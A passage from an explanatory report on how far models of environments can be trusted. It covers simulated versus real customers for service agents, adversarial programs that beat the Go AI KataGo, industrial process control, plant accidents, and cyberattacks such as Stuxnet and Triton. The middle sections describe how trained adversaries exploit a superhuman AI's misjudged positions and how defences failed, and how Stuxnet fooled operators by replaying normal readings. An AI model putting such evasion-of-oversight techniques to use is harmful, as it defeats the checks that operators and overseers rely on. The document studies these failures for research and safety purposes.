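Differences in the transcripts may explain this. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while people often left things out until the agent asked. About 29 per cent of people's messages were very short, compared with 1 per cent of those from customers simulated by GPT-4o, which was polite three times as often. When things went wrong, people complained, while simulated customers were more likely to suggest another approach. An agent that had dealt only with simulated customers would have had little practice with vague or angry ones.

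More capable models did not reliably imitate customers better. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to real customers, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions to make it behave more like the people in the study. Some of its habits improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

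One weakness of the study is that the participants were playing a role, and people spending their own money might be even less patient. The automatic scoring is also doubtful, because participants said that 70.6 per cent of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded. But it scored people and simulators by the same rule, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either group's percentage alone.

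In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users were too easy on some tasks and too hard on others, so a developer could not correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount. They chose 18 of the shop tasks by how often an agent had completed them in five runs with simulated users. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of American participants on tasks it had failed in all five runs, but with only 39.0 per cent on tasks it had completed in three of the five.

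Chance may explain part of the first gap. A task with a true success rate of 20 per cent will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just hard. Chance is less likely to explain the second gap, although each difficulty level had only three tasks.

The simulation's error also varied with the user's dialect. The agent succeeded with 50.6 per cent of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A firm that applied the same correction to both groups would therefore misjudge how well the agent served at least one of them.

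Simulated users can be useful without being realistic. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores them on whether they follow their instructions, such as not giving a phone number until the agent asks for it, and explicitly does not measure realism. Simulated users that follow instructions make a benchmark repeatable. A world model has to meet a harder standard because it must include everything real customers might do.

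### An adversary that plays badly and wins

When an agent fails with real customers, it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from the people and how much from gaps in the agent's model of its environment. The board game Go allows a test without those gaps, because its rules are short and never change, and both players see the whole board. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself, therefore has an exact model of its environment. It is far better than any human in ordinary play.

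In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go AI KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo during training. It could query KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. That version of KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers added a rule against early passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

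Another adversary, trained against the protected program, led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

KataGo normally looks ahead by examining possible future positions. When it examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. When it examined 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

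The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. Its only skill is steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudges. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to do the same by studying the adversary's games, and then won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

KataGo had an exact model of the rules. But Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so the program can't follow every line of play and has to rely on its network's estimate of who is winning. Self-play training made those estimates accurate for the positions that tend to arise in such games, but the adversary steered play into others. The experiment shows that a record of superhuman play can reveal little about the worst case, even when the model of the environment is exact. It isn't evidence against worst-case proofs, because the adversary's strategy would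 have failed against a verifier that could check every reply to every move.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. This almost completely stopped the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries.

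A new adversary won 91 per cent of games against a KataGo network from December 2023 with a different trick, which led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The trick worked when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. The developers then added examples of it to KataGo's training. Another adversary used the ring attack with a larger ring and won 56 per cent of games against the network from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

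For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against each adversary and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth still won 42 per cent of games against it when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used for KataGo, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the defence did make attacks harder.

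The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the network's design was the cause. The new program played at a professional level but lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary trained against it. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that mixes the two types. It was more robust to ring positions but, as Tseng and colleagues note, still vulnerable.

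Tseng and colleagues still see a possible defense. Resisting any one known attack takes little computing, so training against a large enough collection might cover them all. In their arms race, though, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. An attacker in Go can also only place a stone or pass, while someone who writes emails to a purchasing agent has many more options.

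KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a July 2026 match, according to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). But Shin had a two-stone head start, and in the deciding game he had five hours to think while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Many observers had thought even one win would be a success for him.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares deliberate attacks with random faults. An attacker removes some of the moves available to programs that learned poker and other games through self-play. This attacker has more power than the Go adversary had, because it changes the game itself. In one family of small poker games, removing chosen moves had 2.2 times the effect of removing moves at random when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times when it had 5,531. The programs did not recover with further training.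 Even the larger game is tiny compared with a market, but the trend suggests that tests with random faults become less informative about deliberate ones as a system grows.

### From average scores to safety bounds

The experiments on physical systems mostly measure the size of a model's errors, those on people measure agreement with a sample, and those on Go count wins. All of these are averages, which can hide a rare but serious failure. If the polymer model's root-mean-square error of 0.013 came from 100 measurements, 99 of them could be perfect and the last one wrong by 0.13. An engineer who has to keep a reactor from overheating needs to know about that one large error.

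Experiments on people also use samples too small to rule out rare, serious harm. Suppose three people had tried each of the 165 customer service tasks and none of the 495 conversations had caused serious harm. By the 3/n rule from the discussion of slow change, this would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate of serious harm was below about 0.6 per cent. At that rate, an agent that sends 500 emails a day could still cause serious harm about three times a day. The calculation also assumes that future recipients will resemble the participants, which the results for different dialects make doubtful.

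Running more trials against the same kind of opponent doesn't show how a system would do against a different kind. Even a million straight wins against ordinary players would not show how the Go program KataGo would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

The tank proof avoided this problem by relying on measured limits instead of a record of past levels.

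## The record of plant models in service, including accidents and attacks

Experiments isolate one factor at a time, but most are short, and plants have a much longer record. In 1973, engineers at Shell Oil began using a computer with a predictive model to run a process. Their work and similar work in France led to model predictive control (MPC), which is now common in refineries and chemical plants. Its history shows how rough a plant model can be and still work, and how much upkeep it needs.

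### Why a rough model is often good enough

A simple controller watches one measurement and adjusts one valve. MPC coordinates many valves at once, using a model of how each valve affects each measurement. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, describe a cycle that refinery controllers repeat about once a minute:

1. The controller predicts each measurement over a horizon, such as the next two hours.
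2. It searches for the sequence of valve moves that brings the predictions closest to their targets without breaking any limit on valves, temperatures or pressures.
3. It makes only the first move in the sequence.
4. It takes new measurements, corrects its predictions and starts again.

In the second step, the controller typically minimises a sum such as

J = Σ(r − ŷ)² + λΣ(Δu)²,

where r is a target, ŷ is the predicted measurement and Δu is the change in a valve at one step. The weight λ penalises large moves. Raising it makes the controller slower but less sensitive to errors in the model.

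Suppose steam heats a stream of oil, and the model predicts that opening the steam valve by another 1 per cent will warm the oil by 2 degrees. The heat exchanger has fouled, so the true figure is 1.5. To raise the oil from 100 to 120 degrees, the controller opens the valve by 10 per cent, but the oil only reaches 115. Without a thermometer, it would stay there. With one, the reading shows that the prediction was 5 degrees too high, so the controller subtracts 5 from its later predictions and opens the valve by another 2.5 per cent. The oil reaches 118.75 degrees, and 119.69 after the next correction.

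If m is the valve's effect in the model and g is its real effect, each correction multiplies the remaining error by 1 − g/m, which here is a quarter. (This ignores λ and assumes the temperature settles between moves.) The error shrinks as long as g is positive and less than 2m. Even if the model overstates the effect tenfold, the oil will eventually reach 120 degrees. But if the real effect is more than twice the predicted one, the swings grow, and if the model has the wrong sign, every correction makes the error larger. The radio station's weekly corrections to its traffic forecasts succeeded or failed for much the same reason.

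Engineers usually build these models by moving the valves in steps, recording what happens and fitting a linear model to the results. Every process unit is different, and according to Qin and Badgwell it is hard to justify the cost of deriving a model from physics and chemistry. Most of these models therefore don't include conservation of mass and energy, but the plant still obeys both laws, which is one reason the fitted relationships keep working from week to week.

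The main benefit of MPC is that a plant can run closer to its limits, where the most profitable operating point usually lies. If a temperature must stay below 400 degrees and swings by 5 in either direction, operators have to aim for 395. If the controller cuts the swings to 1 degree, they can aim for 399. Running closer to the limit makes the firm more money but leaves less room for error when the model or a sensor is wrong.

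### Thousands of controllers, and how they age

Vendors told Qin and Badgwell of more than 4,600 applications of model predictive control by the end of 1999, over twice as many as five years earlier. Refining accounted for 67 per cent of the applications whose industry was known. The largest controller handled 603 outputs and 283 inputs in a plant that makes olefins, the raw materials for many plastics. The total is only a rough guide, because each vendor decided what counted as one application and many firms had built their own controllers.

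*Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports a more recent survey, conducted in March 2018, of an industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control. Of the committee's 77 members, 66 replied. Sixty-two per cent thought that MPC had a high impact in practice, and 85 per cent expected it to have one in future. Ninety-one per cent thought that PID control, the standard one-valve method, currently had a high impact, but only 18 per cent thought so of adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself as the process changes. The committee was not a random sample of plants, but its low rating of adaptive control fits the earlier survey, which found only two adaptive MPC products on the market.

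People therefore have to keep most models up to date, and they often don't. *Best practices improve control system performance*, an *Oil & Gas Journal* article from the early 2000s, reports that MPC systems commonly lose half their value within three years. It estimates that 65 per cent fail within about three years, including 25 per cent that fail within months. The author worked for a company that sold monitoring software, so he had a reason to stress failure. The figures he cites from other sources are milder. Shell reported that its advanced controllers ran 86 per cent of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants found 77 per cent, which means they were off for about 84 days a year. But these figures may overstate how much the controllers were doing, because operators can leave one running while narrowing its limits until it has almost nothing left to adjust.

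The causes of deterioration are mostly ordinary, such as fouled exchangers, sticking valves, a different feedstock, or a market in which the plant no longer runs at full capacity. *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, cites a Japanese survey in which a third of MPC users called dealing with deterioration a major problem. The writers, who work mainly for a vendor and an oil company, argue that many industries need easier-to-maintain software more than better algorithms. Many engineers already choose very simple models because they are easier to maintain. A model with just a gain, a delay and a response time may fit less well than a complex one, but a non-specialist can see whether its numbers are plausible.

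Successful control also hides the ageing of the model. Kono and Koizumi (2023), in *Model Life Extension for Continuous Process*, point out that a plant may hold its targets constant for months, so its records reveal little about how the process now responds. The usual remedy is to move the valves on purpose, but this disturbs production and requires operators to watch the plant. Kono and Koizumi propose using the occasional routine changes of target instead. Their method relies on the process settling within dozens of hours but ageing over years. They tested it only in a simulation of a small distillation column.

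### Learned controllers in working plants

In early 2022, a controller trained by reinforcement learning ran part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Yokogawa (2022), which supplied the controller, announced the trial jointly with the plant's owner, JSR. The controller had to keep the liquid in a distillation column at the right level and make the most of waste heat while the weather changed. Existing automatic control could not do this, so experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand.

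Engineers first built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller on it. They then checked its decisions against past operating records and live data, and asked veteran operators whether they agreed with its instructions. When the controller took over the valves, the plant kept its existing interlocks and the staff had a plan for malfunctions. By Yokogawa's account, the controller learned from a plant model, so it needed one as much as model predictive control does. ACHEMA's *Trend Report*, a 2026 overview written for a trade fair, instead describes it as learning directly from operating data.

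The owner, now called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller in 2023 after nearly a year of tests. Yokogawa (2023) reported no problems and 40 per cent less steam than under manual control. That figure doesn't show how the controller would compare with another automatic one. A year without problems is modest evidence of safety, because by the 3/n rule it shows with 95 per cent confidence only that serious faults happen less than about three times a year. The interlocks, which work whatever the controller does, provide most of the protection.

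Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* reports that ENEOS still uses the controller routinely, on two valves, and that engineers refined its model during a maintenance shutdown a few weeks after the 35-day trial. Yokogawa had said that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The difference matters because a controller that tolerates changes in the plant needs much less maintenance than one engineers have to adjust.

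In 2025 a larger system began operating at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents control the removal of acidic gases from natural gas. Engineers again trained the agents on a simulator and kept the existing safety functions. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports initial savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, with a detailed evaluation still under way. ACHEMA instead reports a flat 15 per cent. It also reports that an AI system has run a polyester production line at Covestro's site in Dormagen, Germany, since June 2024.

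Reports from people who operate plants are more mixed. A Dow engineer told Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* that specialists at his company had tested an AI adviser for MPC and found it added little to what their existing tools showed. Albemarle, another chemical producer, says AI and analytics save it more than $150 million a year, though much of that comes from predicting equipment failures and quality problems rather than from moving valves.

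Estimates of how autonomous plants are also vary with who runs the survey. In a 2026 survey published by Schneider Electric, which sells automation, 400 executives gave their organisations an average rating of 3.52 out of 5. ACHEMA compares this with a November 2025 poll at a conference of NAMUR, an association of companies that use process automation, where most participants rated themselves at level 2 on a similar scale.

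Lawrence and colleagues concluded in 2024 that deep learning had achieved only limited success in industrial process control despite extensive research. The newer installations are signs of progress, but there are few of them. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), which draws on a deployment at a research factory, predicts further technical, organisational and economic obstacles in production plants.

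### Texas City: a level that nobody could see

All these controllers depend on measurements. In the heater example, a thermometer that always read 120 degrees would have stopped the controller from correcting anything. The people running a distillation tower at BP's refinery in Texas City had a similar problem on 23 March 2005.

The US Chemical Safety Board reconstructed the events in its 2007 report. Workers were restarting the tower after maintenance. It was about 52 metres tall, but its level transmitter covered only part of the bottom 3 metres. For about three hours, liquid flowed into the tower while the valve that should have let it out at the bottom stayed shut. The level rose to about 48 metres, but the control room display still showed less than 3 metres and falling.

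The transmitter measured the liquid level from the buoyancy of a body immersed in the liquid. Once the liquid covered this body completely, adding more did not change the reading. As the liquid grew hotter and less dense, its buoyant force on the body weakened, which the transmitter registered as a falling level. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid eventually spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, forced open the relief valves and erupted from a vent stack. The vapour caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

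The balance equation for a tank could have exposed the error. Feed entered at roughly 130 cubic metres an hour and the tower's cross-section was about 11 square metres, so with nothing leaving, the level had to rise by nearly 12 metres an hour. The plant had flow meters, but nobody combined their readings, and the control system showed the flow in and the flow out on different screens without calculating how much liquid the tower held.

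The operators had also departed from the written procedure, which was to keep the level at half the transmitter's range with the outlet valve on automatic. They had filled the tower higher in most of the start-ups the Board examined from the previous five years, because a low level could interrupt the flow and damage a furnace. Instrumentation failed at Texas City because the transmitter suited the levels in the procedure, and the operators regularly worked above them.

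### T2 Laboratories: a reaction missing from the design

T2 Laboratories made a petrol additive in Jacksonville, Florida, in a reactor that held about 9,300 litres. On 19 December 2007, the reactor overheated and burst, killing four people and injuring 32. The Chemical Safety Board found that the most likely trigger was a failure of the cooling system, which had no backup.

As a reactor gets hotter, the heat from a reaction can grow much faster than the cooling that removes it. Suppose a reaction gives off 100 kilowatts at 180 degrees Celsius, and its heat output doubles with every 10-degree rise. Boiling water in a jacket around the reactor removes 2 kilowatts for each degree the reactor is above 100.

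| Temperature | Heat from the reaction | Heat the jacket removes |
|---|---|---|
| 180 °C | 100 kW | 160 kW |
| 190 °C | 200 kW | 180 kW |
| 200 °C | 400 kW | 200 kW |

At 180 degrees the jacket can cool the reactor, but at 190 it can't, and the temperature then rises faster and faster. If cooling is interrupted long enough for the reactor to reach 190 degrees, the reactor runs away even if cooling returns. A model predictive controller that corrected its model every minute would not help once its valves were already providing maximum cooling.

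T2's owners had developed the process in a one-litre laboratory reactor. In a vessel of the same shape but 9,300 times the volume, each litre has only about a twenty-first as much wall to lose heat through. The owners also missed a second reaction, between the sodium in the mixture and the solvent, which began at about 200 degrees and released more heat. They had sized the pressure relief for normal operation, so it was too small for a runaway reaction. The Board's tests suggested that a relief device set to open at a much lower pressure might have prevented the explosion by venting the reactor before the second reaction began.

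The accident removed two of the favourable properties, because the process stopped changing slowly and its pressure exceeded the limit that the relief system was supposed to enforce. Both problems stemmed from an incomplete list of possible reactions. Such incompleteness is the main difficulty of open-ended environments, but here a laboratory test at higher temperatures would have revealed the missing reaction.

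The explosion happened during the company's 175th batch. By the 3/n rule, 174 batches without an explosion support only the claim that the risk was below about 1.7 per cent per batch. A risk of 1.7 per cent would be very high for a plant that makes a batch every few days. Even this weak claim assumes all the batches ran under the same conditions.

### Attackers who falsify readings or disable trips

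Unlike the accidents at Texas City and T2, Stuxnet was a deliberate attack on the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. The computer worm, discovered in 2010, altered how the machines ran while playing back recordings of normal readings to the operators. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

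Data reconciliation offers little protection against such a recording, because readings taken while the plant was running normally will still balance. Engineers can look for a replay by making small random changes to an input, which the attacker can't predict, and checking whether the readings respond as an old recording would not. The check fails if the attacker can simulate the plant's response, but he would need his own model of the plant to do that.

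In 2017, attackers gained access to the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These are separate computers that shut down the process when it becomes dangerous. The attackers' malware, which researchers named Triton, could have let them alter or disable that protection. A fault during the attack caused the controllers to shut the plant down, and investigators then found the malware. According to the controllers' manufacturer, someone had left a physical key switch in the position that allows reprogramming.

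The proof that the 5-metre tank can't overflow assumes that its trip works even when the ordinary controller has failed. Triton was an attempt to make that assumption false. An attacker who has taken over both the controller and the trip can make them fail together whenever he chooses, however rarely they would do so by chance.

A more recent attack did little damage because the attackers could not change how much water the valve they controlled could release. In April 2025, someone took remote control of a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and left it fully open for about four hours. Norway's police security service later attributed the attack to pro-Russian hackers. The valve released about 500 extra litres of water a second, or some 7,200 cubic metres in total. The riverbed could reportedly carry about 20,000 litres a second, forty times the extra flow, and nobody was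 hurt.

### Bypassed trips and silenced alarms

People can also disable protection without meaning harm. In April 2004, an operator at Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, went to drain a reactor he was cleaning. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that he probably went to the wrong one in a row of identical reactors. An interlock kept the bottom valve shut while that reactor was under pressure. He appears to have overridden the interlock with an air hose that the plant provided for emergencies. Vinyl chloride poured out and exploded, killing five people.

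Opening the valve would have been safe if the reactor had been the one he was cleaning, and the interlock would then have looked like a fault holding up his work. A model of the valve, interlock and pressure would have shown that the valve could not open under pressure. The model would have been correct for the equipment as designed, but it would have left out the hose and a person with a reason to use it.

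Alarms can fail less visibly when too many sound at once. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to the Health and Safety Executive's investigation. At one alarm every 2.4 seconds, people silence alarms to stop the noise and have no time to work out what each one means. Each alarm may have been accurate, but together they made it harder for the operators to understand the state of the plant.

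Operators also override controllers for good reasons. A specialist in operator performance told Chemical Processing about a plant where a belt broke on a cooling fan. The operator realised that the controller would react to the rising temperature by cutting the feed, so he adjusted its model by hand and held production steady during the repair. The plant was back to normal within 20 minutes. Another operator, on the same kind of unit, could say that the controller had cut the feed but not why.

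The Dow engineer said that an operator who can't explain what a controller is doing is "obligated to turn it off". Doing so may protect the plant from a bad model, but it can also take a good one out of service. Forbes and colleagues describe operators who switch off MPC because it lets one measurement drift from its target to bring another closer, and then leave it off for the rest of the shift. They recommend showing operators the controller's predictions and the limits that are constraining it.

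Operators can also override a controller less visibly, by changing its limits. *Steady-State Analysis of Industrial MPC Controllers* (2025) studied a controller with 47 variables at Slovnaft, a refinery in Slovakia, and compared its ideal limits with those its operators had set. The operators had tightened some limits and loosened others to suit conditions at the time, so an engineer who checked only the original design would not be checking the controller in use.

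### Keeping a plant within its limits

In all these cases, matter and energy behaved as physics predicts. The failures were in arrangements that people had to keep in place, such as a transmitter that covered the levels in use, a reliable supply of cooling water, a key in the right position and an interlock that nobody could bypass with a hose. Plants have the five favourable properties only within an envelope, a range of conditions in which the equipment, instruments and people match the model. Staff have to maintain those conditions, and the worst losses happened outside them.

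This pattern is partly due to how plants are designed. Inside the operating envelope, feedback corrects small errors and trips stop larger ones, so a plant nearly always has to leave the envelope before a disaster can happen. Investigators also write long reports about explosions and very few about quiet years, so these cases show how plants fail but not how often. The cases still limit what one can conclude from the success of MPC. Engineers fit MPC models around normal operation, and the thousands of controllers in service are evidence about that region. Both accidents happened outside it: the Texas City tower was filling during a start-up, and T2's reactor had lost its cooling.

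The assumptions behind a plant's safety proof therefore need continual checking. For the 5-metre tank, technicians can time the valve, test the switch and inspect the pipework for new connections.

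## The record of models used among people: economies, epidemics and roads

In the 1970s, while Shell's engineers were using a predictive model to run a process, economists were applying similar mathematics to national economies. Their work is the closest thing to a direct test of whether methods that suit physical plants also suit people. Kendrick (1976), in *Applications of Control Theory to Macroeconomics*, counted about fifty economic models to which researchers had applied control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. The models ranged in size from one equation to more than three hundred.

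### Wiener's doubts and Phillips's machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, its name. When his book *Cybernetics* came out in 1948, friends were urging him to apply the field to social problems. He answered in the book that good statistics of society need long runs "under essentially constant conditions", which rarely exist. His example was the Bessemer process, which made steel cheap from the 1850s. A statistician who pools figures from before and after it gets a longer series, but the earlier and later figures describe different industries. Wiener thought this failure of stationarity made the human sciences a poor place to try out new mathematics.

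Bill Phillips, a New Zealander who had trained as an electrical engineer, was more hopeful. In 1949 he showed economists at the London School of Economics (LSE) a machine that modelled a national economy with coloured water. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* describes a seven-foot assembly of pipes, tanks and valves, in which separate streams stood for consumption, investment, taxes, savings, imports and exports. Turning its crank-wheels and adjusting its cams represented changes in interest rates or taxes.

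Water in Phillips's machine was conserved, and so is money in national accounts, where every pound someone spends is a pound someone else receives. But the accounts don't determine how much of an extra pound of income people will spend. Phillips had to supply that relationship himself, just as a modeller has to supply the outflow law for a draining tank, and households may depart from it as soon as they hear a rumour of layoffs.

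LSE sold about a dozen of the machines to buyers including Harvard, the Ford Motor Company and the central bank of Guatemala. The magazine Cabinet describes a favourite classroom demonstration in which one student ran the Bank of England and another the Treasury. They had the same target for national income but could not coordinate, and the result was always a calamity. The students probably overcorrected, because if each tries to close the whole gap, together they do twice what either expects. With the oil heater in the previous section, corrections stopped reducing the error when their real effect reached twice the expected one.

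Phillips's 1954 paper *Stabilisation Policy in a Closed Economy* applied an engineer's feedback rules to government spending. One rule makes extra spending proportional to the current shortfall in output. Another keeps adding to spending for as long as a shortfall lasts. Suppose output falls £10 billion below its target, each extra pound of spending raises output by a pound, and the government follows the second rule by raising spending every quarter by half the latest shortfall. If each increase takes effect by the next quarter, the shortfall goes from 10 to 5 to 2.5. If each increase takes nine months longer, the shortfall stays at 10 for four quarters. Output then overshoots the target by 12.5, later falls 15 short, and the swings keep growing.

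### Feedback policies on a computer

By the 1970s economists had computers and models fitted to decades of data. To choose policies, they commonly minimised the same kind of sum that model predictive control minimises, with unemployment and inflation in place of temperatures, and taxes or the money supply in place of valves. In *Discretion in the Choice of Macroeconomic Policies*, Garbade (1975) compared a feedback policy for the United States with one that fixed its instruments in advance, and found significant gains from feedback.

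A refinery engineer would check such a result by moving some valves. *Dynamics Stochastic Modeling* points out that the cost of manipulating an economy to learn how it responds is usually unacceptable, and that the engineers who developed these methods dealt with physical responses, not human behaviour. Economists therefore had to calculate the gains from a new policy inside their models, where households and firms usually responded to the new policy in the same way as to the old one.

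### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas attacked that assumption in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People decide what to do partly by what they expect the government to do. A new policy therefore changes the relationships that economists estimated under the old one.

The standard example is the Phillips curve. The builder of the water machine had found in 1958 that British wages rose faster when unemployment was low, and some economists concluded that a government could buy lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Suppose the true relationship, with everything in per cent, is

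unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose unexpected inflation lowers unemployment because workers have already agreed their wages, so labour becomes cheaper for firms as prices rise. Suppose also that people have expected 2 per cent inflation for years. An economist who fits a line to those years gets unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation, which matches the data perfectly. The line predicts that inflation of 6 per cent will permanently lower unemployment to 3 per cent.

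| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| At first | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Once people expect it | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| If the government then reverses the policy | 2% | 6% | 7% |

The prediction comes true at first. Then workers ask for pay rises to match inflation, unemployment returns to 5 per cent, and inflation stays at 6 per cent. Bringing inflation back to 2 per cent raises unemployment to 7 per cent until people expect lower inflation.

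Refitting the line doesn't help. Once people expect 6 per cent inflation, the new line puts unemployment at 8 − 0.5 × inflation, so a government that still wants 3 per cent unemployment will aim for 10 per cent inflation, and later 14. The radio station that republished last week's traffic could settle on a correct forecast, but this government can't settle at 3 per cent unemployment, because unemployment falls that low only when inflation is higher than people expect.

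American figures from the period look much like the table. Between 1969 and 1975, inflation rose from about 5.5 to about 9 per cent and unemployment from 3.5 to about 8.5 per cent. The economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued in the late 1960s that the trade-off would disappear once people came to expect inflation. The episode isn't a clean test, though, because the price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and many Keynesian economists blamed that and other shocks more than any shift in expectations.

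### When a perfect model still gives bad advice

Lucas objected to models that get people's responses wrong. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott showed that even when policymakers know exactly when and how strongly each action will work, choosing the best action at every moment can leave society worse off than it could have been. They wrote that planning an economy is a game against "rational economic agents", not against nature.

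One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose a hundred families would each gain £20,000 by living there if it were safe, or £2 million in all. A dam costs £5 million, and without one, floods would do £10 million of damage to their houses. Nobody should build there, since the total gain is less than the cost of the dam. But once the houses are up, the government's best choice is to pay for the dam, because it costs less than the flood damage. The families foresee this and build. If the government could bind itself never to build a dam, they would stay away, since each would stand to lose £100,000 for a gain of £20,000.

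Model predictive control also recalculates its plan at every step. This is harmless in a refinery, because the temperature of the oil doesn't depend on predictions of what the controller will do next.

In *Should control theory be used for economic stabilization?* (1977), Prescott argued that it should not. He thought economists should instead compare how an economy would perform under different lasting rules. Others, including Franco Modigliani, who had helped to build one of the largest American models, drew a milder conclusion. Modigliani argued that governments could and should stabilise their economies, and defended this view against Friedman in a discussion that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published as *The Monetarist Controversy* (1977).

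### What economists built in reply

Some economists kept the old models but changed how the people in them form expectations. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* does this with versions of two Federal Reserve models, one of them Modigliani's, to simulate different constant rates of money growth. In the example above, the change means setting expected inflation equal to the inflation the policy will actually produce. The model then correctly gives unemployment of 5 per cent for any steady rate of inflation.

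Others built new models, called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, that derive individual choices from people's preferences and the available technology, in the hope that neither will change when policy does. These models are better suited to comparing policies, but they can still omit important variables. Most versions used before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, had no banks that could fail.

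Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* discusses an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's critique also applies to the method he and his colleague Thomas Sargent proposed for evaluating policy. If people have expectations about policy, they must already have given some probability to a change of policy, so an economist can't treat the change as something they never considered. Grossman's solution is to model the policymakers' choices too, which can improve forecasts. But a model that already predicts what the government will do gives economists little scope to advise it to do something else.

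Central banks found the most practical answer in simple rules. John Taylor, who had commented on Prescott's paper in *Control theory and economic stabilization* (1977), proposed the best-known one in 1993:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap,

where the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. With no gap, the rule sets a rate of 4 per cent when inflation is 2 per cent and 7 per cent when inflation is 4. Interest rates rise by more than inflation does, so borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms and demand cools.

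This is proportional feedback, the first of the rules Phillips had studied. It doesn't require a detailed account of why prices rose. People's foresight can also help it work, because firms that trust the bank to bring inflation back to 2 per cent will set their prices accordingly. Central banks consult such rules but don't follow them mechanically. Such a rule keeps inflation near a target most of the time, as a refinery controller does with temperature, but it provides no proof that inflation will stay within a limit.

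### Forecasting deaths and forecasting cases

Epidemics have a balance equation too. Everyone in a population is susceptible, infected, recovered or dead, and epidemiologists can count, at least roughly, how many people move between these groups. The equation doesn't determine how often infected people pass the disease on, which depends on both the virus and how people behave.

In an epidemic, a small change in behaviour soon has a large effect. Suppose each infected person infects 1.2 others on average, and each round of infection takes five days. After four weeks, new infections will be 2.8 times their starting level. If people cut their contacts by a quarter, each infected person infects only 0.9 others, and after four weeks new infections will be 55 per cent of their starting level. A forecaster who doesn't foresee the change will overestimate new infections by a factor of five.

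The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub is an unusually good record because, from April 2020, it collected predictions from dozens of research groups before anyone knew the outcomes. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) scored the forecasts of deaths up to October 2021. Two thirds of the 27 models it compared were more accurate than a naive baseline. The most consistently accurate forecast was an ensemble that combined the groups' predictions. Errors in forecasts 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as in forecasts one week ahead.

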